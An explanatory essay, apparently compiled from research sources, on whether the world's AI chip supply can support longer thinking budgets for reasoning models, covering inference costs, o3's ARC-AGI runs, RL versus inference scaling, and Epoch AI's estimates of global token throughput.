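# Can the Supply of AI Chips Support Longer Thinking Times?

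## What does a longer thinking time use up?

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, runs on specialised chips. Its developer first trains it by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts text well. Running the trained model to produce answers is called inference. Models read and write text in tokens, chunks that average roughly three quarters of an English word, so a 750-word reply is about 1,000 tokens. The model writes these one at a time, and each new token requires the chips to run another pass of the model's calculations.

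Early chatbots started answering immediately. A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 from 2024, is trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps first. These steps are made of ordinary tokens and take as much computing as any others, whether or not the user sees them. A model's thinking budget is the number of tokens (or the amount of computing) it may use on one query before it answers.

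Longer thinking improves answers, at least on some tasks. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) cites research in which using ten times as much computing for inference on a task often helped as much as using three to ten times as much for training. The gains are largest on tasks with solutions that can be checked, as in mathematics and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time. Extra thinking helps much less on questions that people answer by intuition.

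### Ways to spend more on a query

The simplest way for a model to think longer is to write a longer chain of thought, for example 100,000 tokens instead of 1,000. A provider can also run the same question many times in parallel and keep one answer, such as the most common one or one that passes a test. A hundred attempts of 1,000 tokens each also use 100,000 tokens.

An agent is a model inside a program that lets it act (run code, open a file, search the web), read the result and choose the next step. It uses tokens on every turn of this loop until the task is finished. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, the summary of a talk, mentions 20 to 100 turns per task. The model's context, the text it must take into account at each turn, grows as results pile up. NVIDIA describes a test built from recorded coding sessions in which single requests run from 5,000 to 131,000 tokens, with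 a mean of about 27,000. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long, many-turn agent sessions now dominate commercial inference traffic.

### What a query occupies on a chip

All of this runs on AI accelerators, or AI chips. *AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines them as chips that give up performance on other calculations to do AI calculations faster and more efficiently. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best known. *What you need to know about AI chips*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the usual measure of their speed as FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations, such as a multiplication or an addition, that a chip performs each second. The weights and working data are held in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast stacked memory beside the processor. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data can move between that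 memory and the arithmetic units.

A query uses the chips' arithmetic capacity, memory and bandwidth for as long as it runs. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives figures for one case, the large open model Kimi K2.6 running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips.

Take the arithmetic. Kimi has a trillion weights but uses only about 32 billion of them for any one token, and each of those costs one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes roughly 64 billion operations. On top of that comes attention, the step that relates the new token to every token before it, and its cost rises with the length of the context. For a chain of *n* tokens after a short prompt, with *N* active weights and *a* attention operations per earlier token, the total is about

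$$\text{operations}(n) \approx 2Nn + \tfrac{1}{2}an^2$$

The second term is negligible for short answers but becomes the larger of the two for long ones. A chain of thought ten times as long therefore needs at least ten times as much computation, and much more once the chain is long enough.

Memory holds the model's weights and a separate cache for each query. The weights take up 500 GB, and all users of a rack can share one copy. The cache, known as the KV cache, stores intermediate results for every token so far so that the chips don't have to recompute them. Kimi's design compresses this cache, which takes up about 35 kilobytes per token, or 280 MB per query at 8,000 tokens and 3.5 GB at 100,000. The rack has 13.4 TB of memory, so on capacity alone it has room for some 46,000 queries at 8,000 tokens each or about 3,700 at 100,000.

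Long thinking strains memory bandwidth the most. To write one token for each user, the chips must read all 500 GB of weights from memory, which takes about 0.9 milliseconds at the rack's nominal bandwidth of 576 TB per second. Providers process many queries at once, so the queries share one read of the weights. But each query has its own KV cache, which the chips must read again for every token written for that query, and at 100,000 tokens that is about twelve times as much data as at 8,000. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Glossary* defines arithmetic intensity as the amount of calculation per byte moved. Thinking happens while the model writes tokens (decode), which has a much lower arithmetic intensity than reading a prompt (prefill), where the chips process all the tokens at once. During decode, the arithmetic units are therefore idle much of the time until data arrives.

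Then there is the clock. Epoch AI takes 35 tokens per second as a rough minimum that users find acceptable. At that speed 1,000 tokens take half a minute, 100,000 take 48 minutes, and a million take nearly eight hours, during which the query keeps its place in memory. Parallel attempts look good by comparison. A hundred attempts of 1,000 tokens finish in half a minute, and since each context stays short, they need about a hundredth of the attention work of a single chain of 100,000. (Whether they produce as good an answer is a separate matter. Some problems need each step to build on the last.)

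An agent's context grows with each turn, and the model needs all of it every time. If an agent takes 50 turns and each adds 2,000 tokens, the context ends at 100,000 tokens, but a model without a cache would have processed 2.55 million in total. The KV cache avoids most of this repetition. Quilici and colleagues report that the cache already held what their recorded sessions needed more than 95% of the time. But the cache takes up memory while the agent waits for a program to run or a page to load. If the chip clears the cache to make room for other users, it has to compute the same tokens again later. WEKA's *New Research Challenges GPU Utilization as Measure of Inference Infrastructure* (2026) points out that a chip in this state looks fully busy while the task makes no progress. WEKA sells memory systems, so it has an interest in making this point, but the mechanism is real.

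### Counting chips in H100-equivalents

Adding up the world's AI chips requires a common unit. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, uses the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after the Nvidia chip that was the most common AI chip in 2023 and 2024. To convert chips of a given type to H100e, the database divides the chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. 8-bit is a compact number format widely used for inference. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

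The unit's weakness is that it counts only arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H200, for example, is essentially a memory-heavy version of the H100, according to IFP, a think tank. *Hardware Assumptions and Units* lists the same peak speed for both chips, so an H200 counts as exactly one H100e. But the H200 is better for writing long chains of thought, because it has 141 GB of memory to the H100's 80 GB and moves 4.8 TB of data per second to the H100's 3.35 TB.

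Epoch AI calls the H100e an imperfect proxy, and one of its researchers has since built an alternative index. Li (2026), *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, adds memory and communication between chips to the comparison. Communication matters because a model like Kimi does not fit on any single chip, so it has to be split across many chips that constantly exchange data. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian trade-press article, the index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once, each with 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones. On that measure, one GB300, a recent Nvidia chip, is equivalent to eight H200s, though its lead in peak arithmetic is far smaller.

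Measured growth in supply also depends on the unit. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates 4.6-fold growth in inference capacity, compared with 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit arithmetic capacity. The inference index is calculated from specifications, though, and in a check with a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half of the predicted output. The finding that inference capacity grew faster than arithmetic capacity therefore looks more reliable than the size of the gap.

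### The budget as a division sum

What matters for thinking time is how many tokens per second a set of chips can produce for a stated model and type of request. That is its inference capacity, and it leads to a simple piece of accounting:

$$\text{average thinking budget} = \frac{\text{inference capacity} \times \text{share of chips given to queries}}{\text{number of queries}}$$

Capacity here means what all the chips could produce if they did nothing but answer queries. The second factor is needed because AI companies also use their chips to train new models and run experiments. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI policy, mentions reports that something like 60% of their computing goes to research and development. The result covers every token the model writes, including the final answer, but with long thinking the answer is a small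 part of the total.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the chips produce 10 million tokens per second, half of those tokens serve queries, and 5,000 queries arrive each second. The average budget is then 5 million divided by 5,000, or 1,000 tokens per query. If the budget rises to 10,000 tokens and the chip supply stays the same, the chips can serve only 500 queries per second, a tenth as many as before.

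Even that is slightly optimistic, because longer contexts reduce capacity. The owner could double the budget to 2,000 tokens by switching every chip from research to queries, but could do this only once.

Forethought calculates that if a new model needs 100 times as much inference per task, its developer can run it on only 1% as many tasks with the same computing power. Heim applies similar arithmetic to demand and finds that if ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, providers need close to 100 times as much computing power.

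The equation holds when all the chips are in use. If some are idle, thinking budgets can rise for a while without reducing the number of queries answered. Demand for inference peaks when people are awake, so a system with spare capacity over a whole day may still run short in the afternoon.

### The average budget and the largest budget

None of this says much about how long a single query can think. Suppose that in the example one query in 100,000 gets a thousand times the normal budget, a million tokens. One such query arrives every 20 seconds and uses 50,000 tokens per second on average, which is 1% of what the chips produce for users. The other 99,999 would hardly notice. More generally, if a fraction *f* of queries gets *m* times the normal budget, total use rises by a factor of

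$$1 + f(m-1)$$

If *m* is 1,000, total use rises by about 10% when *f* is one in 10,000 and doubles when *f* is one in 1,000.

So the total supply of chips tightly limits the average thinking budget but barely limits the largest one. The limits on the largest budget are mostly other factors, such as hours of waiting, the price, and whether the model can still make good use of more thinking. Forethought stresses that this freedom applies only to inference. A developer can use 1,000 times the usual compute on a deep mathematical problem and the usual amount on everything else, whereas a larger training run makes a model more expensive for every task.

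However, the distinction is useful only if queries that use a lot of compute are rare. A thinking budget that one user in 100,000 needs has little effect on chip supply, but if a tenth of all users want it every day, it accounts for most of the average compute use. The spread of agents makes such frequent use more likely.

The largest thinking budgets grew about a thousandfold in the few months between OpenAI's o1 and its successor o3. By comparison, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If inference capacity rose at that rate and the number of queries stayed the same, a tenfold rise in the average budget would take about two and a half years, and a thousandfold rise about seven and a half. Budgets could grow faster than the chip supply at first because they started small, few people used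 the long ones, and companies could move chips over from other work, but this slack is limited.

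## How fast did thinking budgets grow?

o3 followed o1 by little more than three months. When OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, it published two charts of the model's scores on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The scores rose steadily with the computing used to train the model to reason, and also with the computing it used while answering. Outsiders could not choose how much computing o1 used while answering, however. ARC Prize, which runs puzzle tests for AI systems, pointed out that OpenAI had fixed one setting and hidden it from developers. Anyone comparing two models now had to compare their use of computing as well as their answers.

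On 20 December OpenAI presented results with much larger thinking budgets. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes a test of an early version of o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that are simple for people but that earlier language models mostly failed (GPT-4o scored 5%). At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran o3 at two settings, which differed in the number of samples, or separate attempts, per puzzle. The table gives the results for 100 private puzzles, with the token totals divided by the number of puzzles and the number of samples per puzzle.

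| | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Tokens per sample | about 56,000 | about 56,000 |
| Minutes per puzzle | 1.3 | 13.8 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, compared these runs with o1's in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). Low-compute o3 used more than 10 times as much computing as low-compute o1. High-compute o3 used more than 1,000 times as much and cost about $3,000 for a puzzle that an untrained person would solve for $3. It used 10,000 times as much computing as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model, according to Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*.

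Most of this growth did not come from longer chains of thought. A sample had about the same length at both settings, and the high setting simply used 171 times as many samples. Because samples can run side by side, the wait grew only about tenfold. Even the 56,000 tokens may have been several shorter chains, since a single chain would have had to run at more than 700 tokens per second to finish in 1.3 minutes. (ARC Prize could only speculate about how the system worked inside.)

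The jump also did not require new chips. The high-compute run on all 100 puzzles used 5.7 billion tokens, which the last section's hypothetical chips would generate in under ten minutes at 10 million tokens per second. OpenAI could raise the budget this far because it did so for a test, not for its customers. The o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version.

The dollar figures are less reliable than the token counts, because they were revised twice while the token counts stayed the same. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the original price of the low setting as $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. ARC Prize reported that the high setting used 172 times as much computing, which implies about $2,900 per puzzle. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the prices of another OpenAI model, o1-pro. Ord (2025) noticed that the estimate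 for the low setting had gone from $20 to $200 per puzzle, and presumed that the high setting had gone from $3,000 to $30,000. A later revision, at $80 per million tokens, lowered the figures to $26 and $4,560.

### What the straight lines mean

OpenAI drew the horizontal axes of its o1 charts on a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary axis each step to the right adds a fixed amount, but on a logarithmic one it multiplies by a fixed amount. A straight line on such a chart therefore means

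$$\text{score} = s_0 + k\log_{10} C$$

where *C* is the computing used per question, *s*₀ is the score at one unit of computing, and *k* is the number of percentage points gained each time *C* grows tenfold. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, reads the o1 chart as a climb from roughly 20% to 80% for 100 times the computing, so *k* is about 30. Ten more points always require about 2.15 times as much computing. If a score of 20% takes one unit, 30% takes 2.15 units, 70% takes 46 and 80% takes 100. The first ten points of the climb cost a little over one extra unit and the last ten cost 54.

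The progress on these charts is steady only because the cost grows exponentially, and Ord complains that people read the charts as showing healthy, steady progress. A provider that wants to give every user the better answers needs more chips. If it has just enough for the 20% level, it needs a hundred times as many for 80%. If inference capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and nothing else changes, each further ten percentage points would use up about ten months of growth.

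Plain repetition also requires exponentially more computing for steady gains. *Large Language Monkeys*, which Ord cites, ran models up to thousands of times on the same problems and kept the best solution. Its charts have the same straight stretch between about 20% and 80%. So the line in OpenAI's chart doesn't show that o1 does anything cleverer than trying repeatedly, although Ord guesses that it does. ARC Prize is more confident about o3, arguing that no amount of extra computing would have got such results out of GPT-4.

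The ARC-AGI-1 chart can't settle this, because no o1 and o3 runs on it used the same amount of computing. OpenAI had also trained the tested version of o3, but not o1, on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. That training accounts for part of the gain, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much.

The line has to flatten eventually because no score can exceed 100%, but it often does so earlier. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which plots single models at several thinking levels, describes levelling off as the typical pattern. Beyond that point, extra chips per query are wasted. Ord would count a higher ceiling or a steeper line as substantial progress. A model that only reaches the old scores for a third of the cost shifts the line sideways, and gaining the next ten points still multiplies the cost by the same factor.

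### Was o3 five years early?

Ord also used the cost of o3 to argue about timing. Epoch AI estimated at the time that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 3 each year, and that computing itself became 1.4 times cheaper. Together these would cut costs roughly fourfold a year, or by a factor of 4⁵ (1,024) over five years. On this reckoning, OpenAI had demonstrated what would be affordable in about 2030, and what looked like three months of progress was really five years' worth. Ord stressed that the rates were uncertain. His best guess was that AI systems would pass o3's 88% at human cost within six years. *Scaling inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assumed that costs fell tenfold a year, at which rate a thousandfold fall would take three years.

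Both were too slow. In December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at roughly 1/390 of the cost of the o3 preview, according to OpenAI's own comparison, reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* puts the earlier cost at about $4,500 per puzzle, which makes the new cost about $11.50. The drop took one year, but would have taken more than four if costs had fallen fourfold per year.

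A person still cost less, at $3 to $5 per puzzle. But Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year (a later Epoch AI headline gives a 13-fold fall in the price of AI). At 5- to 10-fold a year, the remaining gap would close in four to ten months, which is still in 2026.

These are list prices, though, so they don't prove that the chips did 390 times less work. ARC-AGI-1 probably also exaggerates how fast costs fall in general. Between o3's two settings, 172 times as much computing brought fewer than 12 extra points, or about 5 points per tenfold increase. When scores rise that slowly with computing, a slightly better model makes hundreds of samples unnecessary, and the cost of a given score falls sharply.

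Costs have fallen unevenly on other tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research on the expected cost of getting one correct answer, which fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500 but only 3.23-fold on AIME 2024. The AIME figure is close to Ord's fourfold rate, which was a reasonable reading of the older trends. His mistake was to expect an extravagant demonstration to become cheaper at the average rate.

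### More training instead of more thinking

A developer can also try to improve answers through reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts problems and the training software strengthens whatever led to a right answer. The choice matters for chip supply because RL uses chips once, before the model's release, while longer thinking takes extra chip time on every query.

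Ord compared the slopes of the two o1 charts. Increasing inference 100-fold raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while increasing RL 100-fold raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord treats the RL slope as exactly half the inference slope, so the same gain takes four tenfold increases instead of two, or 10,000 times more RL to match 100 times more inference.Xusing the RL chart's actual gain of 33 points per hundredfold gives about 4,300 instead. A chart from the o3 launch fits the 10,000-fold figure better, with the score rising from 26% to 88% as RL computing grew 10,000-fold.

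Each tenfold increase in RL improves scores about as much as thinking three times longer. Another OpenAI chart agrees with this, showing that o3, with about ten times o1's RL, matched o1's scores at a third of the cost. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens on two other benchmarks, but this is weaker evidence because Ord doesn't know how much RL went into GPT-5. He only notes that another tenfold increase would fit the pattern.

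All the RL data come from one company's launch charts, which have few data points and cover one competition. OpenAI first published the o1 charts without numbers on the horizontal axis and later released a version with relative values. The evidence on inference is broader. Ord finds the same climb from 20% to 80% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, though he says other combinations of model and benchmark level off sooner or rise more slowly.

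In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI agrees that longer thinking is often a better use of computing than more RL on tasks a model can already do, but it doubts the factor of 10,000. In one study of RL methods, the better method had more than twice the slope of a standard one on comparable benchmarks. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on RL while it was a small part of training costs. The main question is how far such improvements carry over to large models, because the result is very sensitive to the slope. If the RL line were twice as steep, 100 times more RL would help as much as 100 times more inference. The study used far less computing than o1 or o3, so it doesn't show that the slope has doubled for large models. The figure of 10,000 is best read as describing OpenAI's first reasoning models.

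Even on Ord's numbers, RL added little to the cost of training those models. In his illustration, the step from o1 to o3 raised the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training (the initial training on large amounts of text), and answers then needed a third of the tokens. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total cost of training by 5.5. The Decoder reports that Epoch AI expected growth in RL computing, then tenfold every three to five months, to slow to about fourfold a year at around that point. If RL becomes too expensive to expand quickly, more of the improvement has to come from tokens written for each query.

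### The typical answer

The o3 test gives little idea of how much ordinary answers have grown. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI compared token counts from benchmark runs of the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens even without its "extended thinking" mode, and that mode multiplied the number by another 10 to 20, for a total increase of 20- to 60-fold. This is far below the thousandfold rise in the largest budget, and it applies only to users who turn the mode on. Benchmark questions are also harder than most of what people ask a chatbot, so the average across all queries must have risen by less.

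The extra tokens accounted for most of the improvement. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, drew a line through Claude 3.7's scores at different answer lengths and checked how far below it Claude 3.5 fell at its own length. He credited that gap to RL and the rest of the improvement to longer chains of thought. On MATH level 5, a set of competition problems, RL added 6 points and length added 28. The split was 9 and 15 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 4 and 45 on a mock AIME. Between 63% and 92% of the gain therefore requires extra compute for every answer. Ord's calculation assumes that Anthropic built Claude 3.7 from Claude 3.5. Ho and Berg had put the share from length at about half, but the model they used to isolate the effect of RL also wrote longer answers. They also found essentially no gain from reasoning on about a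 tenth of the benchmarks they checked.

Newer models have since needed fewer tokens for the same result. On FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, Epoch AI found that scoring about 27% took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. The cost fell only about threefold, so each of the newer model's tokens was nearly three times as expensive. If the higher price reflects a larger model that does more calculation per token, the saving in chips is also closer to threefold than to the roughly ninefold saving in tokens. Anthropic also made its models' reasoning much more concise between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.

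An agent that thinks more at each step can even think less in total. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports the cost of running OpenAI's newest model through a set of unfamiliar turn-based games at six levels of reasoning effort. ARC Prize used two harnesses, the programs that connect the model to the game. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The provider's harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations.

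| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% for $26,100 | 98.6% for $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,300 | 98.4% for $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,700 | 99.9% for $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,100 | 98.4% for $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,200 | 98.0% for $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,800 | 96.7% for $23,500 |

The right-hand column gives the cleaner comparison because its scores are nearly equal. In that column, the highest reasoning effort cost 26% less than no reasoning effort, probably because a model that has worked out a game's rules wastes fewer turns, and every turn uses tokens. ARC Prize observed that once leading models understand a game, they play it about as efficiently as people do. Memory also helps. Among the games Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in the provider's harness, presumably because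 it didn't have to work out the same things again.

Yet agents also take on bigger jobs. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate. This "time horizon" has grown exponentially for years. Ord objects in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that METR's graphs leave out what the work costs. Unlike Ord, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, concluded that for tasks at each leading model's time horizon, the AI's cost has not risen relative to a person's. The horizon kept doubling roughly every three months even with AI spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost.

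Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates thinking longer about the same task from doing a larger task, which takes more computing even if the model thinks no harder at any step. If the cost of AI relative to human labor stays constant while the length of the longest feasible task doubles every three months, spending on that task also doubles every three months, or sixteenfold in a year. The user gets good value, but the longest feasible task takes sixteen times as much chip time as it did a year earlier unless computing becomes cheaper in the meantime.

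How quickly ordinary use follows depends on how many people hand over such tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. That figure covers everything they run, so it reflects both longer tasks and more agents working at once. At that pace, use would grow 4,000-fold in a year. Because OpenAI controls its own supply of chips, a few hundred researchers might conceivably get that increase from chips moved over from other work, but hundreds of millions of users could not.

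## How many tokens can today's chips produce?

How much longer AI models could think for all those users depends on how many tokens the world's chips can produce each second. Epoch AI estimated that number in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, the source of the earlier figures for Kimi K2.6. Epoch used the chips' specifications to calculate how fast they could run the model in theory, then corrected the result with measurements from real machines.

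By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 1.9 million GB200 chips and 1.5 million GB300 chips, together roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power in FLOP/s. Epoch AI imagines all of them running only Kimi K2.6 in racks of 72, or about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks. A GB300 rack has about 1.5 times the arithmetic speed and memory capacity of a GB200 rack, but the same memory bandwidth.

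Kimi is a practical choice because it is an open model, so outsiders know its size and design, while they know little about the designs of the leading closed models. It was also the best open model on Epoch AI's index of general capability, scoring about the same as the August 2025 version of GPT-5.

Every request in the calculation produces 1,000 tokens of output. The input is 8,000 tokens for ordinary use, 25,000 for a typical request from a coding agent, and 128,000 for an agent deep into a long session. In traffic data from OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many models, the average query had about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens. The worked example below uses a GB200 rack and inputs of 8,000 tokens.

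### Reading the prompt

A rack processes the requests of many users together, as a batch. For each stage of the work, Epoch AI calculates how long the arithmetic takes and how long it takes to move the necessary data between memory and the arithmetic units. The stage lasts as long as the slower of the two:

$$t = \max(t_{\text{arithmetic}},\ t_{\text{data}})$$

It is reasonable to use the longer time rather than the sum because a chip can load the weights for the model's next layer while it calculates the current one. Often one time is also so much longer that adding the other would barely change the total.

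In prefill, the chips process the whole input at once and fill the KV cache. The arithmetic takes

$$t_{\text{arithmetic}} = B L \left(\frac{2N}{F_4} + \frac{aC}{F_8}\right), \qquad a = 2(d_k + d_v)\,h\,l$$

*B* is the number of users in the batch, *L* the number of input tokens per user, *N* the number of active weights and *C* the average context length. *F*₄ and *F*₈ are the rack's speeds in 4-bit and 8-bit operations. Both matter because Kimi uses 4-bit numbers for its weights and 8-bit numbers for attention. As before, *a* is the number of attention operations per earlier token. For each earlier token, the model does *d*ₖ multiplications and additions to compute how relevant that token is, and *d*ᵥ more to mix in its content. It repeats this in *h* parallel units, called heads, in each of *l* layers.

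A GB200 rack can perform 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second. Running 8,000 tokens through 32 billion active weights takes 512 trillion operations, which the rack can do in about 0.7 milliseconds. Epoch AI estimates roughly 1 millisecond per user when attention is included.

Moving the data takes far less time. The chips read the 500 GB of weights once for the entire batch, which takes 0.9 ms, and write a 280 MB cache for each user, which takes 0.0005 ms per user. For 100 users, the arithmetic takes 100 ms and the data movement takes less than 1 ms. Arithmetic limits the speed of prefill because the chips use a single read of the weights to process all 8,000 tokens of every prompt in the batch.

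### Writing the answer

During decode, the model writes one token at a time, so the chips must read all the weights 1,000 times to produce a 1,000-token answer. This takes 868 ms. On every pass, the chips must also read each user's cache, which adds about 0.5 ms per user over the whole answer. The total for *B* users is therefore about 868 + 0.5*B* ms.

The arithmetic takes less time than the memory reads at any batch size. Epoch AI puts the arithmetic at 0.3 ms per user in one place and 0.5 ms in the calculation that follows, but memory bandwidth limits decode at either value.

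Kimi uses a technique called multi-head latent attention, which stores the cache in compressed form. Unpacking the cache for each new token would repeat the same work many times, so the chips calculate directly on the compressed numbers. This takes three to four times as much attention arithmetic as the ordinary method but moves far less data, which is worthwhile when the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle.

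Since prefill leaves bandwidth idle and decode leaves arithmetic idle, a provider can run them at the same time. In chunked prefill, the chips process pieces of the next batch's prompts while they write answers for the current one. The time for a full cycle of reading and writing is then whichever is larger, all the arithmetic or all the data movement:

$$t_{\text{cycle}} \approx \max(1.5B,\ 869 + 0.5B)\ \text{ms}, \qquad \text{output per second} = \frac{1{,}000\,B}{t_{\text{cycle}}}$$

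The two times are equal at about 870 users. Putting different batch sizes into the formula gives the following theoretical speeds for one rack.

| Users in the batch | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11,000 | 1,140 |
| 100 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 870 | 667,000 | 770 |
| 5,000 | 667,000 | 133 |
| 19,000 | 667,000 | 35 |

Going from 10 users to 100 raises the rack's output almost tenfold and slows each user down by only 5%, because the users share the cost of reading the weights. Beyond 870 users the arithmetic units are fully busy, and more users only divide the same output into smaller shares. At 19,000 each user is down to the minimum of 35 tokens per second. (Real racks do somewhat better than the table with small batches. Each token uses only some of Kimi's weights, so with fewer than about 100 users the chips can skip part of the reading.)

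Without chunked prefill, a batch of 870 would take 2.2 seconds instead of 1.3, and the rack would produce 400,000 tokens per second. In practice, the overlap is less complete because the chips must compute attention separately for each user's cache. This has little effect on inputs of 8,000 tokens but a larger one on long inputs, and Epoch AI's full calculation accounts for it.

With longer inputs, the arithmetic units reach full use with fewer users, because the attention arithmetic in prefill grows with the square of the input length while the cache grows only in proportion to it. At 25,000 input tokens, the crossover falls from 870 users to about 130.

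Speculative decoding is another way to ease the bandwidth problem. A small draft model predicts the next several tokens. Because these tokens are already available, the large model can check them all in parallel in a single pass, as it does when processing a prompt. Each predicted token that matches what the large model would have generated saves a full read of the weights and the cache.

The best implementations triple decode speed for a given batch. Prefill doesn't get faster, so Epoch AI estimates that total output improves by 1.6 to 2 times. The technique lets a rack reach the 667,000-token ceiling with fewer users, but it can't raise the ceiling, because at that point the chips have no spare arithmetic capacity for checking guesses. If each pass yields three tokens and wrong guesses add no overhead, the crossover drops from 870 users to about 220, and each user gets an answer much sooner.

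### Correcting the theory

With these techniques included, Epoch AI's theoretical model gives about 610,000 tokens per second for a GB200 rack and 36 billion for all 48,000 racks. Real machines are slower. To find out by how much, Epoch AI used InferenceX, a set of public tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis. According to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, each test runs a particular model on a particular type of chip with fixed settings, and anyone can inspect the logs or repeat the run.

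Epoch AI used 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture as K2.6, on Nvidia chips. It compared the predicted wait for the first token, and the time per token after that, with the measured times. Then it chose three corrections that made the typical error as small as possible:

| Correction | Fitted value | What it accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Compute efficiency | 65% | Chips rarely reach their stated arithmetic speed |
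| Bandwidth efficiency | 30% | Memory falls short of its peak speed, and chips spend time sending data to one another |
| Latency | 5 ms per step | Communication delays, scheduling and uneven loads |

Epoch AI had expected bandwidth efficiency to be higher than 30%. The theoretical model leaves out traffic between chips, so the 30% figure also reflects the slowdown from that traffic.

The uncorrected model overestimated the speed of the test runs fivefold on average, but the corrections lower the estimate for a full GB200 rack only from 640,000 tokens per second (the theoretical figure Epoch AI gives here) to 400,000. The model's error was smaller at high output, where arithmetic limits speed and the 5 ms delay matters less. However, the test systems with the highest output were much smaller than a 72-chip rack, so nobody had checked the prediction at the size that matters most for the total.

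Epoch AI's figure for inputs of 128,000 tokens is probably the least certain of its three results, because InferenceX's fixed-length tests use only 1,000 or 8,000 tokens of input and of output. SemiAnalysis didn't introduce its test with long agent sessions until August 2026, three months after Epoch AI's estimate.

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of output for all the racks, and the number of requests and total tokens read and written that those estimates imply.

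| Input per request | Output tokens per second | Requests per second | Tokens read and written per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 20 million | 180 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 6 million | 156 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 500,000 | 65 billion |

Spread over the world's population, this comes to between 150,000 and 7 million output tokens per person per month.

When the input grows from 8,000 tokens to 128,000, output falls fortyfold, but the total number of tokens the chips process, including input, falls less than threefold. Output drops mostly because the chips have to process more input for each token they produce. In the longest case, they process 128 input tokens for each output token.

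Epoch AI treats every request as a single turn whose input the chips have not processed before, which is a pessimistic assumption for agents. It acknowledges that a more complete calculation would cover whole sessions. If agents reused the cache as much as Quilici and colleagues recorded, the chips could skip most of the prefill, so 500 million tokens per second is likely too low for well-run agents.

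### How much thinking is that?

Long thinking means long contexts, so the lowest of the three rates is the natural starting point. At 500 million tokens per second, the racks would produce 43 trillion tokens a day, enough for about 43 million queries with a thinking budget of one million tokens each, or one query a day for every 190 people in the world. With the usual 1,000 tokens of output and inputs of 8,000, the same chips could answer 1.7 trillion queries a day, or around 200 per person. Making the budget a thousand times as large therefore reduces the number of queries by a factor of 40,000, because the chips also produce tokens more slowly when contexts are long.

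The 43 million figure is rough, partly because a chain of thought differs from an agent's request with a long input. A chain that starts from a short question needs almost no prefill, but the cache that the chips read for each token grows as the chain gets longer.

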